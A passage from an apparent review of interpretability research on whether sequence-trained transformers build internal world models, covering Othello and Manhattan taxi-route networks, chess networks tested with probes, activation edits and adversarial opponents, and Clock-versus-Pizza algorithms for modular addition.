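Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to the two Othello networks from Li and colleagues' original study and to new networks trained on routes through Manhattan. The street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One network learned from shortest routes between the endpoints of real taxi rides, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from random walks.

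| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Legal throughout, with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Othello, synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |
| Taxi, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 8% |
| Taxi, shortest routes with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 3% |
| Taxi, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 100% |

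At least 97% of the synthetic Othello network's games stayed legal, even when detours replaced half its moves. Without detours, the championship network produced only legal games, but replacing 1% of its moves made about a third of its games illegal.

Some of the championship network's low scores may come from how the tests work. A network that has learned to predict good players should give a terrible but legal move a probability below 1%, which the test counts as a rejection. This lowers recall even if the network has made no mistake about the rules. Detours are better evidence because they don't depend on a threshold, and they led the network to make illegal moves. But they also produce positions unlike those in its 140,000 training games, so they show that its competence is narrow without showing what goes wrong inside it.

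The synthetic network's 0.98 is also weak evidence of how it treats late positions reached through very different games. To find different sequences that reach the same board, Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 random games and chose boards that at least two of them had visited. Random games diverge quickly, so most of these boards probably come from the opening, although the continuations sampled from them run to the end of the game.

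Even the best of the three taxi networks failed the compression test on half the states, although all three did very well on earlier measures. Their top choice was a legal turn almost every time, and linear probes identified the taxi's current intersection in 91% to 99% of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes. They generated routes between 6,400 pairs of intersections and fitted a map to them, using an algorithm that used real streets where it could and added new ones only when a route required it. The resulting map had streets labelled northwest that headed east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's own error rate. The map fitted to those routes looked much more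 like Manhattan, so the network's errors were not just random.

The compression score depends heavily on the threshold ε. In a separate run on the random-walk network, lowering ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 raised compression from 0.46 to 0.79, while distinction precision and recall stayed at 1.00 and 0.97. Lowering it to 0.000001 raised compression to 0.99 but cut distinction recall to 0.11. The network was not perfect at any threshold, but the finding that it fails on half the states is partly a result of the threshold chosen. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests networks with adversarial sequences and avoids such thresholds.

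### An accurate map behind the impossible one

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found an accurate street map inside the random-walk network. They averaged the activations at each intersection to get a direction representing that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, these directions identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy.

They then tested whether the network uses this information. When the taxi was one move from its destination, they edited the activations to represent it at another intersection, also one move away but on a different side. The network output the right move for the new intersection in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without an edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the edit used random intersections. To test the streets, they edited the activations to represent an intersection and gave the network a legal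 move. For 77% of streets, the activations grew most along the direction for the correct next intersection.

Beckmann and colleagues trace the bad routes to how the network stores the map. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of the residual stream, so their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. The signal for the taxi's true position weakens on long rides that are still far from their destination, which training almost never included. A wrong intersection can then become more active than the right one and make an illegal turn more likely. Many mix-ups are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves have similar directions. Fine-tuning tests from 2025 showed a similar grouping in other sequence models.

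A network can fail the compression test even if it represents two routes as ending in the same place, because the test also measures whether it can keep track of its position for the rest of a long ride. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that met at the same intersection, and decoded the correct intersection from both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test. When they moved only the destination farther away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

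Strengthening the signal for the correct position after every move raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69, so weak localisation explains some of the failures but perhaps not all. The two networks trained on shortest routes seem to have a more basic problem, where the same method reached 90% accuracy for only 13% of intersections in one and 17% in the other.

Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports a compression score of 0.71 for a network that also learned to predict its own next internal state. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that predicting several moves at once improved compression too.

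The championship Othello network's illegal moves after a detour might come from an incorrect internal board, or from later layers misusing a correct one.

### Many narrow rules

The synthetic Othello network passes these tests, but it does not seem to use one general procedure. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* builds on reverse-engineering work from 2024, which found that many individual neurons follow narrow rules. One neuron in an early layer implements roughly this rule: if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, count B4, C4 and D4 as that player's discs. The rule is often right, since a move to A4 may well capture along that line, but it fails if the move captured in another direction and left an opposing disc on B4. Some other part of the network then has to correct the mistake.

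Neurons in later layers respond to patterns that make a particular move legal, such as a diagonal of the opponent's discs with the player's own disc at the end. To find such rules automatically, the 2025 study fitted a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree predicts the neuron's activation by asking up to four yes-or-no questions in a row about the state of each square, the latest move and the discs it flipped. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

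The researchers tested whether the network uses these neurons as the trees describe by replacing whole groups of them with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its performance dropped sharply when they instead removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values.

A narrower test switched off only the neurons associated with one of two patterns that each make the same square legal. The probability the network assigned to the square fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when the other pattern, the control, did. For the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four block, the probability dropped below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the control. The rules therefore have some of the specific effects the trees predict, but the network usually has other ways to recognise a legal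 move.

The trees accurately describe only part of the network. They fit more than half the neurons in that layer poorly, and earlier layers seem to compute the board state in a more distributed way. The study also cites evidence of circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next without following rules of this kind.

### What happens after an illegal move

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, asked whether the network's activations show when a move breaks the rules. They distinguished three violations: playing on an occupied square, playing on an empty square without trapping any discs, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent. They created examples by replacing one move in a legal game with an illegal one.

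A linear probe distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which also had to identify the type of violation, was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worst on moves onto occupied squares, although recognising those requires the least knowledge of the board. This may be because training games never repeat a square, so the network never had to represent that mistake.

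Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations travel from one move to the next,

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,

where *z*ₜ is the residual stream at move *t*, read after the sixth layer. They compared each step with the usual length at that point in 2,000 legal games. Steps tend to be unusually short after an illegal move, so the detector compares the four steps beginning at a suspect move with the four before it.

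The original detector's AUROC, the chance that a random illegal move scores higher than a random legal one, was about 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing. The best of eight types of sparse autoencoder raised this to about 0.75. At its best threshold, the original detector caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. That is too unreliable for an alarm, and the method still needs games known to be legal. But the results show that researchers can find traces of rule violations in the activations without training a probe on labelled violations.

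These experiments mostly concern illegal moves that the researchers inserted. Cao and colleagues also let the network generate 1,000 games by sampling from its predictions, and 885 were legal throughout, an error rate of about 0.2% per move. Li and colleagues reported a rate of 0.01%, but they counted only the network's top choice, whereas sampling sometimes picks a move to which the network gives very little probability.

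### One board for several games

If the network's rules were tied to particular sequences of moves, a network that learned two games might develop separate mechanisms for each. *MetaOthello* tested this by training each network on an equal mixture of ordinary Othello and one variant. One variant flips only the outermost two discs in a trapped line, another removes trapped discs from the board, and a third keeps the normal rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

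The networks predicted both games in each mixture almost perfectly, and mostly used the same representation of the board for both. With the variant that flips fewer discs, the probe directions for the two games were nearly identical in most layers, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95 (1 means the same direction). With scrambled names, the similarity was only 0.03, but applying a single rotation per layer raised it to 0.98. Rotating random directions in the same way gave only 0.68. Changing a disc in the network's representation with a probe trained on one game altered the predictions for the other nearly as effectively as using that game's own probe.

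The same list of moves can imply different boards under different rules, so the network also has to identify which game is being played. For ordinary Othello and the variant with fewer flips, *MetaOthello* traced this to a small circuit in the fourth and fifth layers. At a point where both games were still possible, ordinary Othello received 48% of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the games. Steering the circuit in one direction raised that share to 68%, and steering it in the other lowered it to 1%. The same format for representing the board can therefore serve several sets of rules, but the network may still use a different procedure to fill it in for each. The study covered only pairs of games and one size of network.

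### Whether local rules can amount to the game

One reading of this evidence is that the network is most faithfully described as a collection of local rules of thumb, which doesn't amount to a model of Othello. Another is that rules that together compute the correct board are a model of the game.

The network's architecture makes it hard to infer much from how narrow the rules are. With only eight layers, the network cannot work through up to 60 moves one at a time. It also cannot start from the finished board of the previous move, because that board is computed in later layers, which the early layers cannot access. It therefore has to run many small computations in parallel, and even a perfect procedure would look like many local checks when examined one neuron at a time.

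The local checks used to get from the board to legal moves may be the rules themselves. A network with a detector for every pattern that makes a move legal would implement the rule correctly, though case by case and less compactly. The step from moves to board is more doubtful. The rule about A4 is a guess, and combining many such guesses may not correct their errors in every game.

The disagreement is also partly about definitions. Vafa and colleagues judge a network by its behaviour, while Li, Viégas and Wattenberg judge it by its internal representations. The latter also allow for a *local* world model, which works for only some states of the world. The championship network might have such a model if its internal board is reliable in expert games. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) treats understanding as a matter of degree. In its account, a system can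 understand something through fragments that are each reliable within limits, though this falls short of the unified account a scientist would want.

The second reading fits the synthetic network better. Its internal board is nearly always right, edits to that board change its moves as they should, and even adversarial detours rarely cause an illegal move. The championship network gives much more support to the first reading. But the results don't show that either network updates the board as a player would, so a list of either network's rules would be a poor guide to how Othello works.

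The synthetic network's remaining errors could help show where its rules fail. If the decoded board is wrong just before an illegal move, the rules that build the board have probably failed. If the board is right, the error more likely comes from how the network computes its move from the board.

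## Chess networks whose moves contradict the board read from them

Chess networks make many illegal moves even when a probe reads the correct board from their activations, so they may not use that board at all.

Chess is a harder test than Othello. A square can be empty or hold one of six kinds of piece in either colour, so a probe must choose among 13 classes instead of three. Pieces also constrain each other from far away. A knight in the centre can be unable to move because moving would expose its own king to a bishop in the corner. Some of the game state is not visible on the board. For example, a player may castle, moving king and rook together, only if neither piece has moved before.

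Chess also has far more human games available than Othello, often with the players' Elo ratings, a numerical measure of strength. Estimating how good the players are can help a network predict their moves, whereas the moves in random Othello games don't depend on skill.

### Finding the pieces without a probe

In an early study, *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues used chess notation to test what a network had tracked. Each move is written as a starting square and a destination, so "g1f3" moves whatever stands on g1 to f3. The researchers could give a network the game so far followed by "g1" alone. If a knight stands on g1, the network should continue with a square that the knight can reach. They could also prompt with a type of piece and check whether the network output a square where such a piece stood.

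The networks named a correct starting square at least 99.6% of the time, and 97.7% of their destinations were legal. Performance dropped when Toshniwal and colleagues cut off the earlier part of the game, which makes sense because the only record of an idle rook's position may be a move made long ago. These tests examine only outputs, so they show that a network can locate the pieces but not how it does so.

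### Deleting a piece

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, examined the internals of two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, that he had trained on 16 million human games from Lichess. The networks read ordinary chess notation ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3") one character at a time and predicted the next character. Their moves were legal 99.6% and 99.8% of the time. Memorisation cannot explain this, because by the tenth turn none of the 100 games in a sample still matched a game in the training data.

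Linear probes with "mine" and "yours" labels classified 99.6% of squares correctly in the larger network and 99.1% in the smaller one. On untrained networks, they reached about 75%, which is high partly because at least half the squares are always empty.

Karvonen then tried to remove a piece from the network's internal board without changing the text of the game. He found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a pawn on c2, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream. He sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that piece. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on that board from 40.5% to 92.0% in the larger network, and from 41.0% to 90.4% in the smaller.

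This test is easier to pass than the Othello one. Without an edit, most failures came from moving the deleted piece, so an edit that only discouraged that one move would score well. But Karvonen also checked the moves made after the edit against the original board, where only 85.4% were legal. At least 6.6% of the moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone, for example because another piece moved onto its square. Suppressing one move would not produce these. However, the edits also made the other pawns less distinct to the probe.

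### Skill as a hidden variable

Karvonen also trained a probe to tell players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network, compared with 69.3% on an untrained one. To test whether this information affects play, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players, subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones, and added the difference to the network.

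This raised the larger network's win rate only from 69.6% to 72.3% in normal games against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, but from 16.7% to 43.2% in games that began with 20 random moves. The skill probe had classified 99.4% of the games with random openings as the work of weak players, so the network was apparently playing badly in part because the opening looked like bad play. This could explain weak moves in strange positions, but not illegal ones, since weak players' games in the database contain only legal moves.

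### Soundness

A legal-move rate is an average over ordinary games, so a network might reach 99.8% and still fail systematically in positions that rarely arise. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, András Balogh and Márk Jelasity test a stricter property called soundness. A network is sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves at least one legal move available.

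A network that always chose the same legal move in a given position would be sound, because soundness does not require a network to consider every legal move. A single counterexample shows that a network is unsound.

To find counterexamples, Balogh and Jelasity let a program play White against the network. The program always makes legal moves, and wins if it draws an illegal reply. Their strongest attacker tries each legal move *a* in turn and looks at the probabilities the network would assign to its replies. It then plays the move that maximises

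*f*(*a*) = max *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*), taken over all illegal replies *b*,

where *M* is the network's predicted probability. In other words, it picks the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply.

A second attacker targets the board probe by playing the legal move after which the probe's reading differs most from the real board. If the network uses the board that the probe reads to choose its moves, this attacker should also cause it to make illegal moves. For comparison, other opponents play random moves, the move to which the network assigns the lowest probability, or the move to which it assigns the highest.

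Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 transformers, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters. They used six collections of games: three of random legal play (500,000, 2 million and 10 million games), 500,000 high-quality games, 8 million games played by Stockfish, and 16 million from Lichess. They trained four networks on each collection. The first learned to predict the next token. The second learned to give equal probability to every legal option, so that it could not confuse bad moves with illegal ones. The other two used the same two objectives but were trained jointly with a linear probe, so that their activations would encode the board position.

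On ordinary test games, the networks trained on the three largest collections made legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time, but none of the 24 networks was sound. Against most of them, the strongest attacker succeeded in nearly all of 1,000 games, and against each of the twelve trained on random play it succeeded at least 97.2% of the time.

The table gives success rates for two networks trained on ordinary next-token prediction. Each game began with a short opening from the training data, except in the last column.

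| Opponent's choice of move | 10 million random games | Lichess, familiar opening | Lichess, after 60 random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to draw an illegal reply | 97.2% | about 38.5% | 86.4% |
| Most misleading to the board probe | 54.1% | about 6% | 24.5% |
| Least likely according to the network | 51.6% | about 7% | 37.4% |
| Random | 67.3% | 10.7% | 49.5% |
| The network's own favourite | 17.2% | 28.7% | 35.1% |

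The Lichess network looked fairly robust only when games began with familiar openings. After 60 random moves (30 by each player), the strongest attacker's success rate rose to 0.864. Like the championship Othello network, the network seems to follow the rules reliably only in the kind of positions that people reach.

### What counts as a failure

Some of these failures are false endings, in which the network wrongly predicts that the game is over. Balogh and Jelasity count these as successes for the attacker. Against the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest attacker caused illegal moves in 44.5% of games and false endings in 50.2%. Random games end only when the rules require it, so a false ending there is clearly a mistake. It is less clearly a mistake in Lichess games, because about 70% of them end early, usually when a player resigns. When the opponent played the moves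 that the Lichess network itself rated most likely, false endings occurred in 21.2% of games and illegal moves in only 3.0%.

Game length also complicates the results. The Lichess network trained to give equal weight to all legal moves had the highest legal-move rate, 99.98%, yet it lost 91.4% of its games against a random opponent, compared with 10.7% for the ordinary Lichess network. This is probably because a network trained on strong play soon checkmates a random opponent, while one that treats all legal moves alike takes much longer to finish a game. After the opening, the ordinary network's games lasted 50 moves on average and the other network's lasted 132. Many of the networks break down abruptly after 150 moves, the length of the longest game in their training data, so failures beyond that point may have more to do with unfamiliar sequence lengths than with chess.

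Game length cannot explain the main result. Balogh and Jelasity trained 24 more networks with a different architecture, LLaMA, and these made most of their errors before move 150. The strongest attacker still succeeded at least 97.9% of the time against all but the four networks trained to predict the next token in Stockfish or Lichess games.

### A board truer than the moves

Balogh and Jelasity conclude from several pieces of evidence that in most of their networks, the board a probe reads plays no causal role in the choice of moves.

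The attacker that targeted the probe made the probe less accurate, but in all three columns of the table it led the network to make fewer illegal moves than random play did. Reducing the probe's accuracy evidently did little to cause errors in the network's own play.

When this attacker did succeed, the probe was usually right and the network wrong. For the networks trained on the three largest collections, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves would have been legal on the decoded board. In 22 of the 24 networks, most of the illegal moves contradicted both the real board and the decoded one. (The article's text describes these percentages the other way round, as the share of moves that are illegal on the decoded board, but only the table's caption fits its conclusion.)

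Training the probe and network together barely helped. On 10 million random games, it raised the probe's accuracy from 95.5% to almost exactly 100%, and from 88% to almost 100% when easy empty squares are left out. But the strongest attacker's success rate went from 97.2% to 97.6%.

Finally, they compared two gradients at the last layer. One is the direction in which changing the activations would most increase the network's error in predicting the next token, and the other is the direction that would most increase the probe's error in reading the board. If the network and the probe relied on the same information, one might expect these directions to be similar. The average cosine distance between them ranged from 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means they are at right angles.

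### Why the last layer is the wrong place to look

All of these probes read the last layer. In a transformer, the output layer turns that layer's activations directly into a score for each token using weighted sums. Whether a bishop can reach a square depends on combinations of pieces along a diagonal, which a weighted sum over the board cannot compute in general. A network that uses a board to find legal moves therefore has to do so before the output layer.

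This fits the Othello results, where Hazineh and colleagues found that edits in the last two layers had no effect. Karvonen's chess results show the same pattern. He repeated his deletions on the 8-layer network, editing one layer at a time:

| Layer edited | Moves legal on the altered board | Difference from no edit, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7% | −33.3 |
| 2 | 23.0% | −18.0 |
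| 3 | 47.6% | +6.6 |
| 4 | 73.4% | +32.4 |
| 5 | 85.5% | +44.5 |
| 6 | 77.2% | +36.2 |
| 7 | 56.8% | +15.8 |
| 8 | 42.5% | +1.5 |

Editing the last layer did almost nothing, while editing the fifth alone came close to the 90.4% that Karvonen achieved by editing several layers. If he had tested only the last layer, he might also have concluded that the network did not use its representation of the board.

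Another reason the gradients are weak evidence is that the activations have 768 dimensions, and in so many dimensions two unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine similarity of two random directions averages zero with a standard deviation of 1/√768, or about 0.036, so cosine distances between 0.96 and 1.04 are typical. The gradients would also be unlikely to line up in a network that does use the board. In random games, most of the next-token error comes from not knowing which legal move the program picked, and a better representation of the board would not reduce that error. In the jointly trained networks, the probe makes almost no errors, so its gradient is tiny and the direction means little.

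Angles between directions can also be a poor guide to their causal effects. *MetaOthello* found that probe directions from two versions of the game were only moderately similar but about equally effective for editing the board.

The weak attack on the probe is harder to dismiss. If the network had represented the board wrongly in its middle layers, the mistake would probably still be visible at the end, so an attacker that produces wrong readings should also produce wrong moves. But some wrong readings may be the probe's own mistakes. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces as white or black, the coding that made linear probes fail in Othello, and their probes were biased towards reading squares as empty. Even in the ordinary Lichess network, the probe misread about 8% of the squares that held a piece or that it read as holding one. An attacker that seeks out such errors may find positions that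 the probe misreads even though the network represents them correctly.

A network that does use the board could still make a move that contradicts it, by locating every piece correctly and then misapplying a rule. The types of error support this explanation. Moving a piece that isn't there, or one of the opponent's, would show that the network had the wrong board. But the most common errors included moving a piece that could not legally move, for instance because it had to stop a check, and a mixed group of errors such as jumping over pieces and illegal castling. The strongest attacker produced more of these rule-based errors than the others did.

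With joint training, the middle layers may also start choosing a move before the network has worked out the whole board. A probe that reads the board perfectly from the last layer shows only that the network has worked it out by then. In Karvonen's 16-layer network, the decoded board did not become highly accurate until the twelfth layer.

### An experiment that would decide

Balogh and Jelasity have good evidence that their networks are unsound, and that a correct board at the last layer does not guarantee a legal move. Their evidence does not rule out that the networks sometimes use a board. Karvonen's edits show that a network trained on much the same Lichess games does use one, but his networks had different sizes and read a different notation, so his result may not hold for theirs.

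Repeating the edits on Balogh and Jelasity's own networks would settle this. Researchers would train probes on every layer, using "mine" and "yours" labels. Then, following Li and colleagues, they would change one piece in the network's internal board and check whether the predicted moves fit the new board better than the old one. The best edits would make new moves legal, such as by removing a piece that blocks a rook, because merely suppressing one move could not pass that test. Edits of the same size in random directions would be the control. If edits to the middle layers made the moves fit the new board while edits to the last layer did not, the networks would be using the board, and the original probes would have been applied to too late a layer.

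If edits to the board representation failed at every layer, the case that the network does not use it would be much stronger. It still would not be conclusive, because a network may partly repair its computations after an edit, as Nanda and colleagues suggest for Othello.

The same edits could help explain individual illegal moves. If correcting a wrong board in the middle layers made the network's move legal, the wrong board caused the error.

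### Playing like a weaker player

The Lichess networks contain a correct board that their moves sometimes contradict. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied the related question of whether a network that imitates weak players still represents what those players overlook. It used Maia-2, a transformer that predicts human moves at a chosen rating. Unlike the networks above, Maia-2 receives the position itself, so it does not have to reconstruct the board from a list of moves.

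The researchers collected 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at its lowest rating setting but plays the best move at higher ones. They then trained linear probes for 172 chess concepts that a program can compute exactly from the board, such as whether a knight attacks two more valuable pieces at once, or whether the piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Some of the concepts came from earlier work on the chess program AlphaZero. The probes were about 96% accurate, and for a typical concept their accuracy varied by only 0.57 percentage points across the 11 rating settings.

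That stability comes partly from the network's design. Maia-2's early layers process the board the same way at every rating. The rating enters only in the attention steps of two later blocks, which add to what the early layers have computed, so the low rating settings were unlikely to erase much of the board.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the output layer, leaving the activations unchanged. For ratings below 1200, the share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. An output layer trained only on activations from the highest rating setting still reached 80.0% at the lowest setting, so the activations at the lowest setting contained the information needed for the better move in much the same form.

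But a retrained output layer is itself a kind of probe, so it shows what the activations contain but not how the original network used them. The researchers also trained a separate layer for each of 71 concepts, using only positions in which the best move dealt with that concept, for example by capturing a poorly defended piece on a particular square. This is a narrower task than choosing a good move in general, and on positions chosen for other concepts the layers mostly did worse than the original. They may have learned little more than to favour certain captures. Amplifying related features found by a sparse autoencoder raised the share of best moves to 42.7%, compared with 16.3% for random features, which is better evidence that Maia-2 uses the concepts.

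The ground truth here is also less certain than it is for legality. The rules determine whether a move is legal, but no one can calculate the best move in most positions, so Jiao and colleagues relied on Stockfish. They counted a move as a blunder if it cut the estimated chance of winning by more than 10 percentage points, which in an even position is equivalent to losing slightly more than a pawn. A deeper search could change some of these blunder labels, but not the labels for the 172 concepts.

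### Which architectures keep the exact board

Researchers can also train a network to output the board, which avoids the question of readouts. Walker and Lyons (2026) did this with 10 million Lichess games in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*. After every move, the network must predict 75 labels: the 64 squares, whose turn it is, castling and *en passant* rights, and two move counters. A prediction counts as exact only if all 75 are right.

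They compared a transformer with three recurrent architectures (SLiCE, Mamba-3 and Gated DeltaNet). A transformer can use all the previous moves at every step, but it has only a fixed number of layers to work out their combined effect. A recurrent network keeps a memory that it updates after each move, much as a person moves pieces on a board.

At about 8 million parameters, the transformer was exact on 74.4% of positions from human games and the recurrent networks on 96.6% to 99.1%. At roughly 40 million parameters, all four were nearly perfect on human games, so Walker and Lyons also tested them on random legal play. Random games average about 328 single moves, compared with 69 for human games, so in one version of the test the researchers cut the random games to the lengths of human games.

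| Largest network of each type | Human games | Random, human lengths | Random, full length | Random, full length, 64 squares only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 99.96% | 97.38% | 72.93% | 81.25% |
| SLiCE | 99.95% | 96.60% | 73.46% | 84.97% |
| Mamba-3 | 99.99% | 99.03% | 81.13% | 92.08% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 99.96% | 98.71% | 61.19% | 87.44% |

Mamba-3 did best throughout, but the other recurrent models did not always beat the transformer. The transformer beat SLiCE on the shorter random games, and Gated DeltaNet came last on the full-length ones. Gated DeltaNet's low score came largely from errors in the move counters, since it reconstructed all 64 squares more often than the transformer did. The final results come from one training run per configuration, so small differences may not repeat.

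In the main version of SLiCE, numbers in the memory can mix within small groups at each step. A simpler version that updates each number separately was exact on 5 to 22 percentage points fewer positions in the shorter random games. Mixing may help because moving a piece transfers information from one square to another.

Most of these failures don't show up in the scores for single labels. On full-length random games, the largest transformer got 99.33% of labels right but tracked only 4.87% of games from start to finish without an error. Even Mamba-3 tracked only 10.83%.

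## Modular arithmetic, where rival accounts of one algorithm can be tested

Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing a sum by a fixed number *p*, so with *p* = 7 the sum of 3 and 6 is 2. Small networks can learn to get every such sum right, whereas chess networks still make illegal moves. But researchers disagree about how these small networks compute the sums, and therefore about which readout is faithful.

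The task is also small enough to check completely. With *p* = 113 there are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of inputs, so a computer can run the network on every pair and record all the activations, which is not feasible for Othello. If exhaustive checking can settle a dispute about a network's algorithm, it should be able to here.

Researchers first became interested in these networks because of *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples early and then, much later, suddenly starts getting new ones right. Alethea Power and colleagues reported it in 2022 in small transformers trained on algorithmic tasks.

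### Adding angles on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs for *p* = 113 and then reverse-engineered it. They concluded that it adds numbers much as people add hours on a clock face, an algorithm now known as the Clock.

On this account, the network places each number *a* on a circle at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the *frequency*. With *k* = 1, consecutive numbers are one step apart on a circle of *p* points, and with *k* = 2 they are two steps apart. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, then combines the two inputs using the school identities

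cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*),

sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).

A full turn brings a point back to where it started, so the remainder takes care of itself. To score a candidate answer *c*, the network compares the combined angle with the angle for *c*:

cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)) sin(*wc*) = cos(*w*(*a*+*b*−*c*)).

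This equals 1 when *c* is correct and is smaller otherwise. The network does the same at several frequencies and adds the results. Leaving out the weight it gives each frequency, the total is

score(*c*) = Σₖ cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/*p*).

For 3 + 6 with *p* = 7, the scores are:

| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
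| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Sum | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With *k* = 1 alone, the right answer scores only 0.377 higher than its neighbours. With *k* = 2 alone, the next-highest scores belong to 5 and 6 instead, so adding the two frequencies widens the right answer's lead to about 1.60.

Nanda and colleagues found that their network relied on five of 56 possible frequencies. A weighted sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's scores across all inputs and candidate answers. In the MLP, a layer of 512 neurons that follows attention, they found ten directions, two for each frequency, that closely matched the cosine and sine of *w*(*a*+*b*).

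They then tested the account with ablations, which remove part of a network's computation to see how its performance changes. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network much worse, while removing everything else from the scores cut its loss (the error that training minimises) by 70%. Keeping only the ten directions in the MLP halved the loss, and removing just those ten made the network do worse than guessing.

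These results are strong evidence of which frequencies the network uses, but weaker evidence of how it combines the angles, because a network that combined them differently would also fail without its main frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues used the same ablations to define two *progress measures*, which track the algorithm during training. *Restricted loss* is the network's error when it can use only the five key frequencies, and *excluded loss* is its error on the training examples when it can use everything except those frequencies. For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training examples, and excluded loss fell along with training loss. From then until about pass 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, so the network was starting to rely on the key frequencies although it still failed on new sums. Its performance on new sums improved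 suddenly only after that, as a training penalty on large weights removed the memorised answers.

So the jump in accuracy had a gradual cause. Researchers can't use these measures to forecast such a jump, though, because they need the finished network to know which frequencies to track.

### Averaging the two points

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found a different algorithm in networks trained with *p* = 59. In some of these networks, they fixed the attention so that it always gave the two inputs equal weight. The Clock has to multiply the cosines and sines of one input by those of the other, and they held that a transformer uses attention to do this. They therefore expected the networks with fixed attention to use an algorithm other than the Clock.

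It can simply average the two points on the circle. The midpoint has the coordinates

½(cos *wa* + cos *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) cos(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2),

½(sin *wa* + sin *wb*) = cos(*w*(*a*−*b*)/2) sin(*w*(*a*+*b*)/2).

The midpoint therefore lies in the direction *w*(*a*+*b*)/2, which is half the angle the network needs, or in exactly the opposite direction if the shared factor is negative. Doubling the angle gives *w*(*a*+*b*) in both cases. The midpoint's distance from the centre stays in the result as an extra factor:

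score(*c*) = Σₖ |cos(π*k*(*a*−*b*)/*p*)| cos(2π*k*(*a*+*b*−*c*)/*p*).

Zhong and colleagues call this the Pizza, because the midpoint falls inside the circle, in a slice belonging to the right answer.

For 3 + 6 with *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the two points are nearly opposite, so their midpoint is close to the centre and the extra factor is only 0.22. The right answer, 2, still comes first, but its lead shrinks from 0.377 to 0.084. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the two points coincide and the factor is 1. The Clock therefore gives the right answer the same score in both sums, while the Pizza gives it a score more than four times as high for 1 + 1 as for 3 + 6.

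Researchers can therefore tell the two apart by checking whether the score for the right answer depends on *a* − *b*. Zhong and colleagues measured this with *distance irrelevance*, which divides the typical spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference by their spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference largely determines the score, as in the Pizza.

They also compared how small changes to each input's embedding, the vector representing that input, affect the score. The Pizza uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so changing either one has the same effect, whereas in the Clock the effect of changing one depends on the other.

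| | Attention fixed | Attention learned |
|---|---|---|
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Similarity of responses to the two inputs | 99.4% | 33.4% |
| Accuracy using three circles only | 91.4% | 100% |

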